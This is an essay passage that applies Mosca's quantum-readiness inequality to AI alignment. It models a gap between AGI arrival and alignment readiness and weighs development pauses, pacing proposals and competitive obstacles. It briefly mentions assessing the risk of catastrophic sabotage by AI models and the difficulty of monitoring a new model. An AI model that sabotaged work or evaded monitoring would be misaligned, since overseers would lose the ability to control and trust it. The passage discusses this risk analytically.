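People who protect secrets from quantum computers also have to be ready before a technology arrives. Michele Mosca, who runs the expert survey on code-breaking machines, proposed a rule for deciding when to worry. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the encryption, and z the years until a code-breaking machine exists. There is a problem if

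x + y > z

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 15 years, and the hospital needs seven years to replace its systems. Messages it sends just before it finishes in 2033 should stay secret until 2048. But an eavesdropper can store encrypted messages today and read them once a code-breaking machine exists, and half of the experts in the latest survey thought there was about an even chance of one by 2035. If one arrives that year, the eavesdropper could read those last messages 13 years too soon.

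NIST, the American standards agency, has set deadlines of 2030 for discouraging the vulnerable systems and 2035 for disallowing them. These are looser than the rule would suggest for such data. A hospital that waited until 2035 to switch would still be using the vulnerable systems in 2034 to send records that it needs to protect until 2049. A login, by contrast, has to stay secure only at the moment of use, so x is close to zero and the same deadline leaves a much larger safety margin.

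A similar sum for alignment would add the years needed to develop the methods to the years needed to test and adopt them, then compare the total with the years until the system that needs them arrives. Alignment methods still have to be developed, whereas a hospital can already get quantum-resistant encryption. NIST published its first standards for it in 2024, after cryptographers had spent years trying to break the candidates. Most of the time the hospital needs to switch is therefore spent finding and replacing old software, and a manager can estimate how long that takes.

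Nobody has proved that the new encryption is secure, and in 2022 two researchers broke one of the remaining candidates in about an hour on a single processor core. But the attack came during testing, before anyone depended on the system, and other candidates survived. People disagree about whether alignment has any comparable remedy. Anthropic believes its present methods are enough to show that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by its current models is very low, though not negligible. It makes no such claim about the models it expects next, so for those models y includes the time needed to invent new methods.

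### When AGI comes first

Suppose AGI is six years away and arrives on schedule. Suppose also that alignment readiness is currently estimated to be four years away, but its date slips by half a year every year. Readiness will then take 4 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or eight years, so the world will have AGI for two years without reliable methods to align it.

The gap appears even though both slip rates are ordinary and the methods keep improving. A forecaster who compared only the two current horizons would have expected readiness to come two years early.

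Slowing AI development is one way to close the gap, but how well it works depends on why the readiness date slips. The next table shows what happens if developers work at half speed from now on.

| Case | AGI arrives after | Readiness arrives after |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 years | 8 years |
| Half speed, if readiness slips because AI keeps raising the standard | 12 years | 5.3 years |
| Half speed, if it slips because alignment has hidden difficulties of its own | 12 years | 8 years |
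| Half speed, if alignment research also slows because it needs the newest models | 12 years | 16 years |

If the rising standard is the cause, slower development both delays AGI and halves the slip rate to 0.25. A much smaller delay would be enough, though. By year six, the gap between the methods and the standard has shrunk from four years' work to one. If developers paused development then for one year, the standard would stay still and the methods would catch up.

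If alignment is harder than researchers think, the stop would have to last two years. And if researchers can't make progress without new models to study, slowing down lengthens the dangerous period from two years to four.

There is some evidence for each case. Anthropic's laboratory trial would have been more useful if new models had come out less often. Most of the experiments by Chen and colleagues used small models that anyone can download, so a pause wouldn't have stopped them. But nobody could have measured how hard Astra was to monitor before it existed. Each year of delay probably adds some readiness, but less than a year's worth.

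### Proposals to slow down

Companies have already paused training for short periods. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until the 28th, as it described in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models until it was confident it had more safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Pauses of a few weeks give a company time to fix a known fault, but they would hardly affect a two-year gap.

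Amodei proposed a larger plan that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It would place independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and finally establish international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the aim and promised to match that step, according to the news agency ANI. The evaluators could show whether a company is ready, but they wouldn't slow progress by themselves.

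Anthropic's roadmap now also has a deadline of 15 January 2027 for proposals on how governments could directly target the pace of AI development. The company's reason is that AI research automated by AI could speed up progress so much that safety measures can't keep up. The deadline is soft, since Anthropic may instead publish its reasons for deciding against a proposal.

Others reject the idea. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His approach works if each company can recognise when it isn't ready and will accept the losses from waiting. President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

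Competition is the most serious obstacle. If a company stops for a year while its rivals continue, it delays AGI by no more than its lead over them. Amodei applied the same point to countries in 2025, arguing that restricting chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could use for interpretability. In the example above, a one-year lead would be just enough if the rising standard were the only cause of delay. On Amodei's own dates for powerful AI and for a reliable scan, even two years would be too short.
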